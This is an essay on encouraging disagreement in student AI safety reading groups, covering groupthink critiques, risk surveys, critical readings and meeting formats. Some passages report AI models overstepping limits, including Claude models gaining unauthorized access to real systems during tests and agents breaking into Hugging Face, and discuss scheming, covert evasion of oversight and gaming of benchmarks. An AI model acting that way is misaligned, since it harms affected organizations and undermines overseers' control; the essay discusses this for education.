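# Encouraging disagreement and avoiding echo chambers in student AI safety reading groups

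## What student AI safety groups do and why they were accused of groupthink

A student AI safety group is a university club whose members study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Their main concern is usually existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe (informally, "doom"). Their typical activity is a reading group, in which a handful of people meet regularly to discuss set texts. New members usually join through an intro fellowship, an introductory course of six to eight weekly meetings. Despite the name, participants are seldom paid. The facilitator who leads the discussion is often a student only slightly ahead of the participants.

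Many of these groups began inside university groups for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. In 2022 and 2023, people who had passed through those EA groups, or had looked at them and stayed away, published complaints that organizers steered students toward conclusions, notably about AI safety, while claiming to help them think. The usual charge is groupthink, meaning agreement that comes from the wish to fit in rather than from the strength of the arguments. A group with severe groupthink is an echo chamber, where members mostly hear their own view repeated and either never meet opposing views or discount them. People in EA discuss these problems as matters of "epistemics", meaning the habits by which a person or group forms and corrects beliefs.

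### From a shared syllabus to a funded network

The standard course began in January 2021, when Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher who worked at OpenAI, wrote a curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) *AI safety university groups*, a 2022 guide for organizers, describes a format in which participants spent about two and a half hours a week on readings and exercises, then met for ninety minutes in groups of four to six with one facilitator. Facilitators had to know the readings, but the job was otherwise supposed to be fairly straightforward because they had written guidance. The guide also suggests leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to look more mainstream. Its author knew of 16 groups with significant AI safety activities, most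 of them effective altruism (EA) groups, and raised the figure to about 30 in November 2022.

The EA group in Cambridge, England, ran an online version for students elsewhere. BlueDot Impact grew out of that effort and now maintains courses that student groups adapt. Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, lists four of them, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and explains that groups can use the curricula without asking permission. On BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, an AI safety expert facilitates every two-hour meeting of around eight people, but a student society that uses the same readings has to find its own facilitators unless it joins a scheme such as AI Safety Collab (2025), an eight-week course for which local groups pool their facilitators.

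Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, funded the groups for years. In July 2025, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Open Philanthropy was handing this work to Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits and trains people for AI safety. Pathfinder's "fellows" are the organizers of student groups. Kairos offered each group $500 to start, further money based on a budget, and regular calls with an experienced organizer. Kairos counted 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in the fall 2025 round.

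The program has grown quickly since. Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder went from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos as a whole. Part of that will fund a dedicated groups team and regional organizers who each support several groups. Kairos is also funding a search for new founders. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative looks for potential founders on LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord, interviews them briefly, and helps them until they apply to Pathfinder.

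This spending is openly meant to recruit people. Kairos measures its programs by how many people go on to full-time AI safety jobs, around 80 so far. A recruiting program can still teach people to think, but its staff may want something different from a meeting than a student who came to examine an open question.

### Alice and Bob

A student posted the first of the two best-known complaints on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in 2022. The student had known about EA for years and had looked into the local university group but stayed away, as had several friends. Organizers still recognize one friend's story. He had joined an intro fellowship at another university, where the organizers used the opening session to present the foundational arguments and invite criticism. When he gave some, they thanked him but had no satisfying reply. They then built the following sessions on the claims he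 had disputed and never returned to his objection. He later used "too EA" to describe anything that seems to invite a free choice while pushing toward one answer.

The essayist drew on cases like this to imagine two students at their first meeting. Alice has argued with communists and crypto enthusiasts, and she expects people with a new worldview to have arguments she can't answer on the spot. She suspends judgment and disputes some assumptions, but the group thanks her without answering, and she is unimpressed. Bob arrived at university without much direction and would like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments thrill him. He is unsure whether they are right and wouldn't know how to find out if they were wrong, but he hopes they are true. An organizer under pressure to produce committed members will spend time with Bob. If many groups make that choice, the essayist argued, the movement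 will slowly come to have more people like Bob than like Alice.

One reader replied that Alice and Bob are speculation, and that someone could as easily invent an independent-minded skeptic who loves the group and an aimless believer who joins another club. That objection is fair, though the essayist claimed only "little traces" of damage to the movement's thinking. The essayist also conceded that a drive for full commitment makes more sense in AI safety than in, say, government policy, because one person working full-time on AI safety may be worth more than a hundred sympathetic machine learning researchers who do nothing about it. But the essayist claimed that the best AI safety researchers reason unusually well, so a group that puts off careful doubters may be trading the best recruits for the worst. The essayist gave no evidence for that claim, but a reader who accepts it has a reason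 to care about Alice even if recruitment is the only goal.

### Banerjee's account of Columbia

The second complaint came from Dave Banerjee, who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group. In his August 2023 post, *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he also explains why he left the movement (Banerjee, 2023). He had loved the intro fellowship, and three months after joining he went to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for people who build longtermist groups. (Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.) The others at the retreat talked confidently about ideas that were new to him. He nodded and told himself not to change his mind too much, but he heard nearly everyone call AI safety the most important cause and went home believing it.

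It bothered Banerjee more that people in EA circles then rewarded him socially for saying he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, without asking for his reasons. Once he began to doubt, he had to explain why he dissented. He wished experienced members would more often ask newcomers why they take AI safety seriously, and suspected they hold back partly because asking might lead a promising recruit to change their mind.

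He also caricatured the eight-week course. In his version, the early weeks cover effective charities and animal welfare, followed by existential risk, longtermism and AI, each presented as something to take more seriously than everything before it. In the seventh week, participants discuss what they think, and the facilitator lectures anyone who speaks against EA. He admitted that he was exaggerating, but thought the description was most accurate when the organizer was new and excited. Readers replied that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups at universities, already advises facilitators to guide a discussion rather than push a view. That advice shows what CEA wanted, but not how student facilitators actually run their discussions.

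Organizers' pay also drew criticism. Banerjee called what he received for running the group outrageous, and one commenter added that an organizer whose income depends on promoting a cause may come to believe in it without noticing. Pay practices have since changed, at least in AI safety groups. Under Pathfinder's 2025 terms, only selected graduate students could get a stipend for their time.

### The dispute over retreats

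Banerjee's most specific argument is that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system". A newcomer in an unfamiliar place, among people who seem to know each other, will avoid standing out by disagreeing with the organizers. Someone who hears a confident claim on an unfamiliar subject would normally go away and read the other side, but a five-day retreat leaves no time for that because participants are there to talk to people. So the newcomer provisionally trusts the people there, and any later checking has to overcome a belief the newcomer already holds.

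Jessica McCurdy, whom CEA (2023) lists as the lead of its university groups team, replied under the post. She apologized for his experience and agreed that retreats are a high-variance tool, but rejected the immune-system analogy. She wrote that most people never get several clear days to consider big ideas and what to do about them, and that a retreat gives them that time and the company of people who have already acted on such ideas. Her own first retreats were intense and often left her feeling that she did not belong, but she was still glad she went. She also strongly favored participants having other communities to go home to, where people would push back.

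She defended retreats by pointing to their benefits, which Banerjee had not denied, and did not answer his point about time. Her wish for outside friends who push back suggests that she saw some of the same danger. Another commenter, who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote that its intensive reasoning workshops deliberately used that kind of atmosphere to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this inherently risky, but was impressed that the workshops taught ways of thinking better without pressing any conclusion, even though many of the staff were convinced that existential risk needed urgent work. If that account is right, the problem is combining an intense setting with a conclusion the hosts want people to reach. An organizer could still hold a retreat and leave an afternoon free for reading opposing arguments.

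### How agreement can arise without argument

Both critics describe groups whose members converge on one view. Several processes could cause this convergence, and a remedy for one may not work on another.

Deference means holding a belief because someone else holds it, without assessing the argument. Banerjee feared that committed students end up with views strikingly similar to those of the people who compiled the syllabus. Several commenters pointed out that some deference is reasonable. An undergraduate who is new to the subject should be weighing other people's arguments rather than inventing new ones, and will often reach the popular answer. To an outsider, this looks much like deference. One commenter who had sat in on fellowship discussions at Ivy League universities saw what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation.

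Social reward affects what people say they believe, and perhaps later what they actually believe. One commenter recalled a new member of a university group who said they "should" think AI safety was the top cause but, when asked directly, named mental health. Other commenters said that senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area had instead pressed them hard on why they worried about AI. One of them suggested that easy approval comes mainly from group leaders and fellow students, which would expose newcomers to the problem.

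The evidence that some organizers set out to persuade is stronger than the rest because it comes from organizers themselves. Banerjee once hosted a retreat for students from four universities and thought it went well socially, but felt he had failed because he had convinced nobody. The 2022 essayist quotes a community builder who would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

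A group can also become uniform without anyone changing their mind, if doubters stop coming. A second former organizer commented on Banerjee's post that he had left his club because others would not engage with criticism of AI safety. The members who remain would then be prone to group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussing it together.

Banerjee leaned toward this last explanation. He suspected that he overestimated how much facilitators influence people, and that the students who become committed are mostly those whose outlook already fitted. If so, better facilitation would improve the discussions but have little effect on which students are still attending by spring.

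The testimony shows that the pattern occurs, since some of the witnesses describe their own conduct, but it cannot establish how common the pattern is. It is mostly first-person, comes from people with a grievance or a stake, and concerns EA groups, chiefly at selective universities. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada reported seeing none of these problems and suggested that Banerjee's title should have been "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". However, the Waterloo group ran no intro fellowship, paid nobody and spent its time on projects, so it lacked most of what Banerjee blamed. There is even less evidence from AI safety groups themselves. *AI safety university organizing* gathers opinions from the organizers of thirteen groups, not from the people who left.

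### MacAskill's proposal and what came of it

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, also answered Banerjee. He wrote that he had felt the same social pressure, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI, and that his biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he would have formed different ones around different people. He thought the problem was fundamental, because a group that is trying both to find out what is true and to change the world has conflicting aims. To someone who expects the world to end soon, a person who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful". He added that leading researchers were often much less certain than the atmosphere suggested, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were skeptical of existential risk from AI.

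He mainly suggested that AI safety become its own movement, to protect effective altruism, which could then go back to asking how to do the most good without one answer crowding out the others. A commenter objected that separate groups and conferences might narrow the range of opinion further, because people who disagreed about priorities were at least still talking to each other. The reply was that plenty of AI safety people would still attend EA events. Someone else proposed that AI safety follow the model of global health, where most work happens without a movement.

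Student AI safety groups have largely separated from EA groups. Pathfinder takes only groups that focus on AI safety or policy and refers EA groups to CEA. Recruitment gave another reason to separate, besides MacAskill's. Earlier in 2023, *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, by an organizer who had helped set up MIT's AI safety group, reported about five times as many applications for AI safety programs as for EA ones after similar publicity, and much better attendance by graduate students and professors. Machine learning professors may raise objections that first-year students interested in altruism would not.

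The same organizer conceded that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking, and that raising it there felt "slightly unnatural". This is understandable, because participants in an EA fellowship compare AI with causes such as malaria and factory farming, and so naturally ask whether it deserves priority. A course on AI safety assumes that it does, and nobody will question this unless the facilitator does. The commenter's worry therefore looks sound about the syllabus, even if the membership has become more varied. Some organizers saw the gap early. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, posted on 21 August 2023, addressed it less than three weeks after Banerjee wrote.

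### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, the accusation of groupthink had spread from student clubs to the profession they feed into. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, friends and partners in a few cities, and warns that as a result groupthink "may be mistaken for truth". When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The article also cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a tight-knit group of believers may read too much into results, as researchers who taught language to apes did fifty years ago. Transformer discloses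 that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds Kairos.

This matters to student reading groups because they get their texts, speakers and career advice from the same small community, and a group cannot easily have a wider range of views than its sources. However, it is not evidence about any particular group.

Some of the conditions Banerjee described in the groups have grown stronger. He had regretted pushing new members toward the Global Challenges Project's workshops. Kairos now runs those workshops, considers short residential events the best way it knows to get people to switch to full-time AI safety work, and planned six of them, with about 30 people each, between June and November 2026. Kairos also finds that many more applicants already "get it" about loss of control and cite events such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing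 AI models. Because these applicants come with their own reasons for concern, organizers have less persuading to do, but they also have fewer people in the room who start out unconvinced.

The selection of organizers is worth watching for the same reason. In 2023 McCurdy wrote that the most common reason CEA declined to support a group was that its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the important arguments around them. She also wrote that her team raised counterarguments when interviewing applicants. Topaz's posted entry requirements for Pathfinder are a strong interest in AI safety and enough knowledge to explain the core concerns to a beginner. Chin and Rodskog screen founders for "mission alignment", knowledge of the field, initiative and free time. Neither list includes the ability to explain the case against AI safety concerns, though interviewers may well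 go beyond these lists.

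## Presenting AI risk as a contested question through readings and guests

An organizer who can explain the case against AI safety concerns still has to tell newcomers how many informed people accept it. The figure newcomers are most likely to hear is 5%, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It is the median of 1,321 answers to a question about how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares reprint the question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

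The 5% median is misleading on its own. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times as high, because some respondents gave very high answers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A student who hears only one of these results will think either that researchers agree the risk is small or that they are alarmed, depending on which result it is, even though they all come from the same survey.

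Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned toward alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers reply that they asked about apocalyptic outcomes in four wordings, with a median answer of 10% for one and 5% for the others. The similar results make it unlikely that the estimates were a fluke of wording, but they don't show that the people who answered were typical.

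Newer surveys have used different questions. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, autumn 2025) drew on a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers and suggested that they are not concerned. This is compatible with the older result, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry about other things instead.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, to ask how far they agreed with nine statements. Of the 111 who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. On a five-point scale, where 5 is strong agreement that the risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27, industry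 staff 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Only about ten safety researchers replied, most of them from one fellowship, but the gap is large. The people who write AI safety syllabuses probably have quite different views from the wider profession.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This correlation doesn't show that skeptics only need to read more, though student groups will like that explanation. The correlation would look the same if people who were already worried were more likely to read the literature. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

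Some participants will ask a chatbot how large the risk is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models learned from human writing on the subject, so their answer is not an additional expert opinion.

A facilitator could truthfully tell a first meeting that most AI researchers who answer surveys think extinction or anything like it is unlikely, that a large minority put the chance at one in ten or more, and that AI safety researchers are much more worried than other AI researchers. Defining "doom" also helps because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, some estimates cover only extinction and others include permanent disempowerment.

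### Deciding what to teach as open

In 2008, the philosopher of education Michael Hand defended the view that teachers should treat a question as controversial, and leave it open, only when people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. Disagreement alone, even among experts, is not enough. If it were, a teacher would have to leave open whether vaccines cause autism. Hand argues that education should teach students to believe things on good grounds, and that a teacher who presents a well-supported claim as one option among several misrepresents how strong the grounds for it are.

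By this test, it is settled that AI models sometimes do things their testers never sanctioned. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic has little reason to invent incidents that reflect badly on its own models.

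An informed person could see the incidents as an engineering mistake or as an early sign of what more capable systems will do. In those four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked back the letter.

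The probability of extinction is even more open to dispute. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks don't answer the question, because training may have taught the models to game them.

A workable rule is to present a claim as open to debate if the facilitator can name someone who knows the main evidence, still rejects the claim, and has a reason the facilitator can't answer. Student facilitators will sometimes fail to answer a bad objection, so in doubtful cases they should ask someone who knows more before the meeting. The rule applies whether or not facilitators share their own view.

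False balance is also an error. A session that gave equal time to the idea that models never misbehave would leave participants with a worse picture of the evidence than they had before. Less obviously, a debate between the two extremes can also mislead. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A debate between them would leave out the view that extinction is unlikely but still worth preventing.

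### Objections that AI progress has overtaken

Criticism also goes out of date, and a syllabus that relies on old objections makes the skeptics' case look weaker than it is. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) is the best historical list, with objections from interviews with 22 people in effective altruism sorted under more than thirty headings. The interviewees either doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem.

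The interviewees had volunteered through an online invitation for people who thought concern about AI risk was overblown. Sixty percent had spent 50 hours or less on the subject, and more than half did not work with AI. One reader commented that people with more exposure would have had better arguments. Facilitators can therefore use the list to anticipate what participants may say, but it is a poor guide to the best case against the course.

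Several of the objections rested on what AI could not do at the time. One interviewee thought the pace of development gave no reason to expect human-level AI soon, and another said that after decades of training the systems were "still idiots". *Why I support prosaic alignment* (Halberstadt, 2026) says that AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. Someone else asked what had already gone wrong, and the incidents above are examples. The assumption that a human would always look at an AI's solution before anyone carried it out has also failed, since Mythos 5 acted on real systems by itself in the institute's tests.

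The claim that AI doesn't "take the reins" and improve itself is weaker than it was, though nobody has refuted it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees signs that its models' ability to do automated research and development is accelerating, and that staff use two of its strongest models heavily for coding. People still direct the work, and faster research falls far short of the sudden explosion of ability that the interviewees had in mind.

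Other objections have lasted better:

- Intelligence may not turn into power easily, because chance and other people's decisions shape events.
- An AI system that needed chips, money or factories would need human cooperation to get them.
- Large organizations would resist a takeover once they suspected one.
- Models may absorb some human morality from the text they learn from.

No mathematical proof supports or refutes the first three, and the generally good behavior of current models has added support for the fourth. One interviewee also worried that belief in the risk traces back to a few respected thinkers. Better AI cannot resolve that worry, because it is about the community.

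Trötzmüller hoped to build something like Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation. A commenter objected that such a site suits a field with a strong expert consensus, which AI risk lacks. The commenter added that a young field gains more from engaging its skeptics. The same objection would apply to a group that prepares a rebuttal to each heading.

### Critical readings in three directions

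A critical reading is a text assigned because it argues against a claim the course otherwise supports. If every critic on the syllabus thinks the risk is overstated, participants may wrongly assume that nobody holds a more pessimistic position than the course's. A course therefore needs critics on more than one side, and they should believe what they write.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a good choice for the view that the risk is overstated. They expect AI to be as important as electricity but to spread through the economy over decades, because organizations change slowly and dangerous uses attract regulation. That would leave time to build ordinary controls such as monitoring and audits. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss. The best reply is that AI companies adopt their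 own systems much faster than the rest of the economy does. Anthropic's staff were relying on "Model 2" for their own work while the company had no plans to release it. A dangerous system used this way could do harm before the rest of the economy had begun to adapt.

Critics can accept the risk and still think the field studies it badly. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They fault researchers for relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions and describing models in terms of human motives. A defender can now point to incidents on real systems, but a critic can answer that nobody has established why the models acted as they did.

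A second dispute concerns "prosaic alignment", which means using methods close to today's to make models behave. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) describes the objection that these methods probably won't work on superintelligence but companies need them to release products, so the research speeds up the companies without making anyone safer. Halberstadt replies in the companion post on prosaic alignment that people will probably have to ask a descendant of today's models to solve the harder problem, and that it must be trustworthy enough to help. Both posts are about a page long. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* is a good companion reading because Herd and cousin_it (2026) wrote opposing statements, revised them in response to each other, and moved a good deal closer to agreement.

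*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the obvious text for the view that the danger is greater than the course suggests. They argue that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would displace humanity. One reply is that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want, because they learn from human writing.

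evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, suits a group that finds the book too sweeping. The author, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, considers most current models pretty well aligned and remains very worried about future ones. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, goes further and suggests that the risk could exceed 10% even if models behave well in the vast majority of cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replies in the same post, disagrees and expects most of the danger to come from systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals.

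Most of the texts in the second and third directions come from LessWrong, a forum at the center of the AI safety community. They present real disagreements, but between people who share many assumptions, so at least one critic should come from outside that community. The choice of readings should also depend on the audience. Field cites an earlier interview study in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical arguments.

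### One pairing: Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Participants can examine a disagreement most closely when two texts address the same claim. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk that its own models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in explaining the change.

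Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. The first, on which much of the rest depends, is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving signs. For example, the third claim is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this partly by noting that it found no such misalignment in earlier models or in its tests, but this is weak evidence if a model could have hidden it. Other claims are that known misbehavior will do little harm and that the company would probably limit the damage from most of what it has missed. Anthropic concedes that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes.

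METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its response in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

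A facilitator could assign Anthropic's summary and list of claims first, ask each participant to write down which claim the argument depends on most, and then hand out METR's review. Participants would see reviewers accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, which a debate for and against AI risk rarely shows. They could also discuss how long the risk rating will stay accurate, since a risk that is low because the models lack ability may rise with the next model.

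The reviewers had limited independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR also shares Anthropic's view that the question deserves serious study, so reading the report and the review together cannot replace reading someone who thinks the exercise is misguided.

A group with more time could compare two METR reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risks of AI automating research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, the reviewers thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, the reviewers had extensive non-public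 data. They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Counting the critical readings

A group that adapts a curriculum from BlueDot Impact or another group inherits its editors' choice of readings. An organizer can check in an evening whether those readings include disagreement. They can list the course's main claims, such as that AI may soon outperform people at most work, that it could pursue goals its developers did not intend, and that safety research can reduce the danger. They can then mark each core reading whose author argues against one of those claims, not counting texts that raise an objection only to answer it. Optional readings are left out because participants can skip them.

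Ideally, two people count separately, one of whom has doubts about the course, since a committed organizer may count a text as criticism when a skeptic would see it as reassurance. They should also record the direction of each critical reading and the week in which it appears. Four critical texts in the last week would come too late to affect earlier discussions, as the seventh-week discussion does in Banerjee's caricature.

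The right proportion varies by course. Under Hand's test, a week on the probability of extinction needs a reading by at least one author who thinks it is very low, while a week on documented incidents doesn't need a text denying that they happened.

### Inviting a skeptic

A single guest can change newcomers' views considerably. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for extinction risk, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and the AI safety community. Kestin and Soares matched the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, and this group also gained the most confidence. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their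 estimate and two lowered it.

Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as genuine updates in belief. But Soares had a stake in that reading, and the audience was already worried, with a median answer between 40% and 60% beforehand. There was also no comparison event with a skeptical speaker, so the newcomers may have moved toward the views of whoever was on stage. A student group could test this by asking the same question before and after a skeptic's visit. Until then, it should not assume that a moderator's counterarguments will balance an advocate.

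The guest should sincerely hold the skeptical view and know the subject well enough to answer questions beyond a prepared talk. Organizers could start with machine learning professors at the group's university. An economist who studies how technologies spread could argue that AI will be adopted slowly, and a critic who thinks the field has chosen the wrong methods could speak at another session. Someone who denies well-documented events is a poor choice, because participants will dismiss the guest and perhaps skepticism in general.

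Before the visit, participants should read something by the guest, preferably a piece the guest has chosen. The organizer should send the guest the course readings that the piece disputes. Participants can try to summarize the piece's argument in terms the guest would accept and bring a question whose answer they don't already know, but the organizer should not assign a rebuttal.

A room of people with prepared refutations puts the guest on the defensive and makes it hard to follow any one objection to the end. It also shows newcomers with private doubts how the group treats people who voice them. Trötzmüller's interviews are a better model. He set out to understand people rather than convince them, and raised counterarguments only when they helped him understand. He did not meaningfully change his position, but he came to appreciate the variety of objections much more deeply.

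The group should then return to the guest's best objection at its next meeting, as the organizers in the 2022 essay failed to do.

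## Running a meeting in which people disagree

Most weeks a reading group has no guest, so disagreement has to come from the participants, who often keep their doubts to themselves. According to the August 2023 post on epistemics in AI safety outreach, some people go along with the reading or the facilitator, while others skim the text, or notice that it confuses them, and believe the conclusion anyway.

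The post mostly suggests small changes to the meeting. Participants should read during the session. The facilitator should ask someone to summarize the argument, check whether people can argue strongly for or against it, and invite them to disagree. Organizers should not hold conversations to persuade people. The post also suggests keeping in touch with the wider machine learning community and perhaps running workshops on reasoning, provided the aim is to improve thinking rather than to get people to take unconventional ideas seriously. Organizers can take the invitation to disagree too far, however, and the post warns against a "kumbaya environment" in which people voice bad ideas and nobody pushes back.

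The author also gave reasons why all this may be overrated. People might do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters, while people who examine the arguments might end up confused and do nothing. Groups may already reason well enough, or have better uses for their time. These points are somewhat persuasive for a group that exists to fill jobs, but much less so for one that promises to help students think. The last reason is that alignment researchers disagree so much that an organizer may mistake an unfamiliar view for bad reasoning. This is a good reason to judge a meeting by how people argue rather than by what they conclude.

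A two-hour meeting could run like this:

| Minutes | Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Return to an objection from last time | Organizers thank a critic and move on |
| 30 | Read the text together in silence | People accept an argument they haven't read |
| 5 | Write down a private judgment | People copy the majority |
| 25 | Pair people who differ; each states the other's case | People attack a view that nobody present holds |
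| 40 | Discuss as a group | Members talk each other into a more extreme view |
| 10 | Vote again and log unanswered objections | Doubts vanish when the meeting ends |

### Reading together and judging alone

The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT have run two-hour meetings without homework, alternating silent reading with discussion, and their organizers preferred this to reading at home. Most texts took 20 minutes or less. Slower readers needed about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so the organizers printed extra readings for people who finished early. Reading during the meeting helps people disagree, because someone who has only skimmed a text can't say which premise they reject and will probably defer to someone who can. It also means that everyone has read the critical text.

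Participants should write down how far they agree with the main claim, and one reason, before anyone speaks. In *Getting an Honest Answer*, Levy, Yardley and Zeckhauser split each of 22 audiences, more than 1,100 people in all, in half. One half answered a two-choice question with anonymous clickers, and the other half raised their hands. The show of hands tended to produce more lopsided results, which suggests that people looked around and joined the majority. In seven of the audiences, people had chosen their own seats, so the two halves of those audiences may have differed to begin with.

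Seeing other people's votes can also affect what someone thinks after a discussion. *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?* describes an experiment in which biology instructors at the University of Wisconsin at La Crosse had 629 students vote on a question, discuss it with their neighbors and vote again. Half of the class sections saw a bar chart of the first votes before the discussion, and the two halves swapped for the next question. Students whose first answer was not the most popular one switched to it 33% of the time without the chart and 49% of the time with it. The popular answer was correct on 14 of the 15 questions, so the chart mostly moved students toward the truth, but a group voting on whether people will lose control of AI can't assume that its most popular answer is correct.

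### BlueDot's voting exercise with a hidden ballot

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) includes an exercise called "Common AI safety arguments", which takes 33 minutes. BlueDot wrote it for the March 2024 run of its AI alignment course and replaced the plans that June, but a student group can still use it. Participants vote on six statements:

- Transformative AI will arrive in the next 15 years.
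- It will resemble existing technology, such as language models.
- People won't give control to systems that they don't understand.
- Humans and AI systems will end up competing for resources.
- Well-behaved AIs will defend us against bad ones.
- Aligning AI with human values requires us to "solve" moral philosophy.

Participants spend five minutes voting by gut response, then ten minutes in pairs looking for differences in their votes and the beliefs behind them. A 15-minute group discussion starts with one or two people summarizing what their pair said. In the last three minutes, everyone writes down a takeaway, such as where they changed their mind or what they have become unsure about. The facilitator can add up to two questions that participants raised earlier in the session.

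The statements are well chosen because some are reassuring and others alarming, so a newcomer can't please the facilitator by agreeing with all of them. The voting method is weaker. Participants vote in a shared table with their names beside their answers, and every answer starts at "Neutral", so a hesitant person can wait to see how others vote or simply stay at "Neutral".

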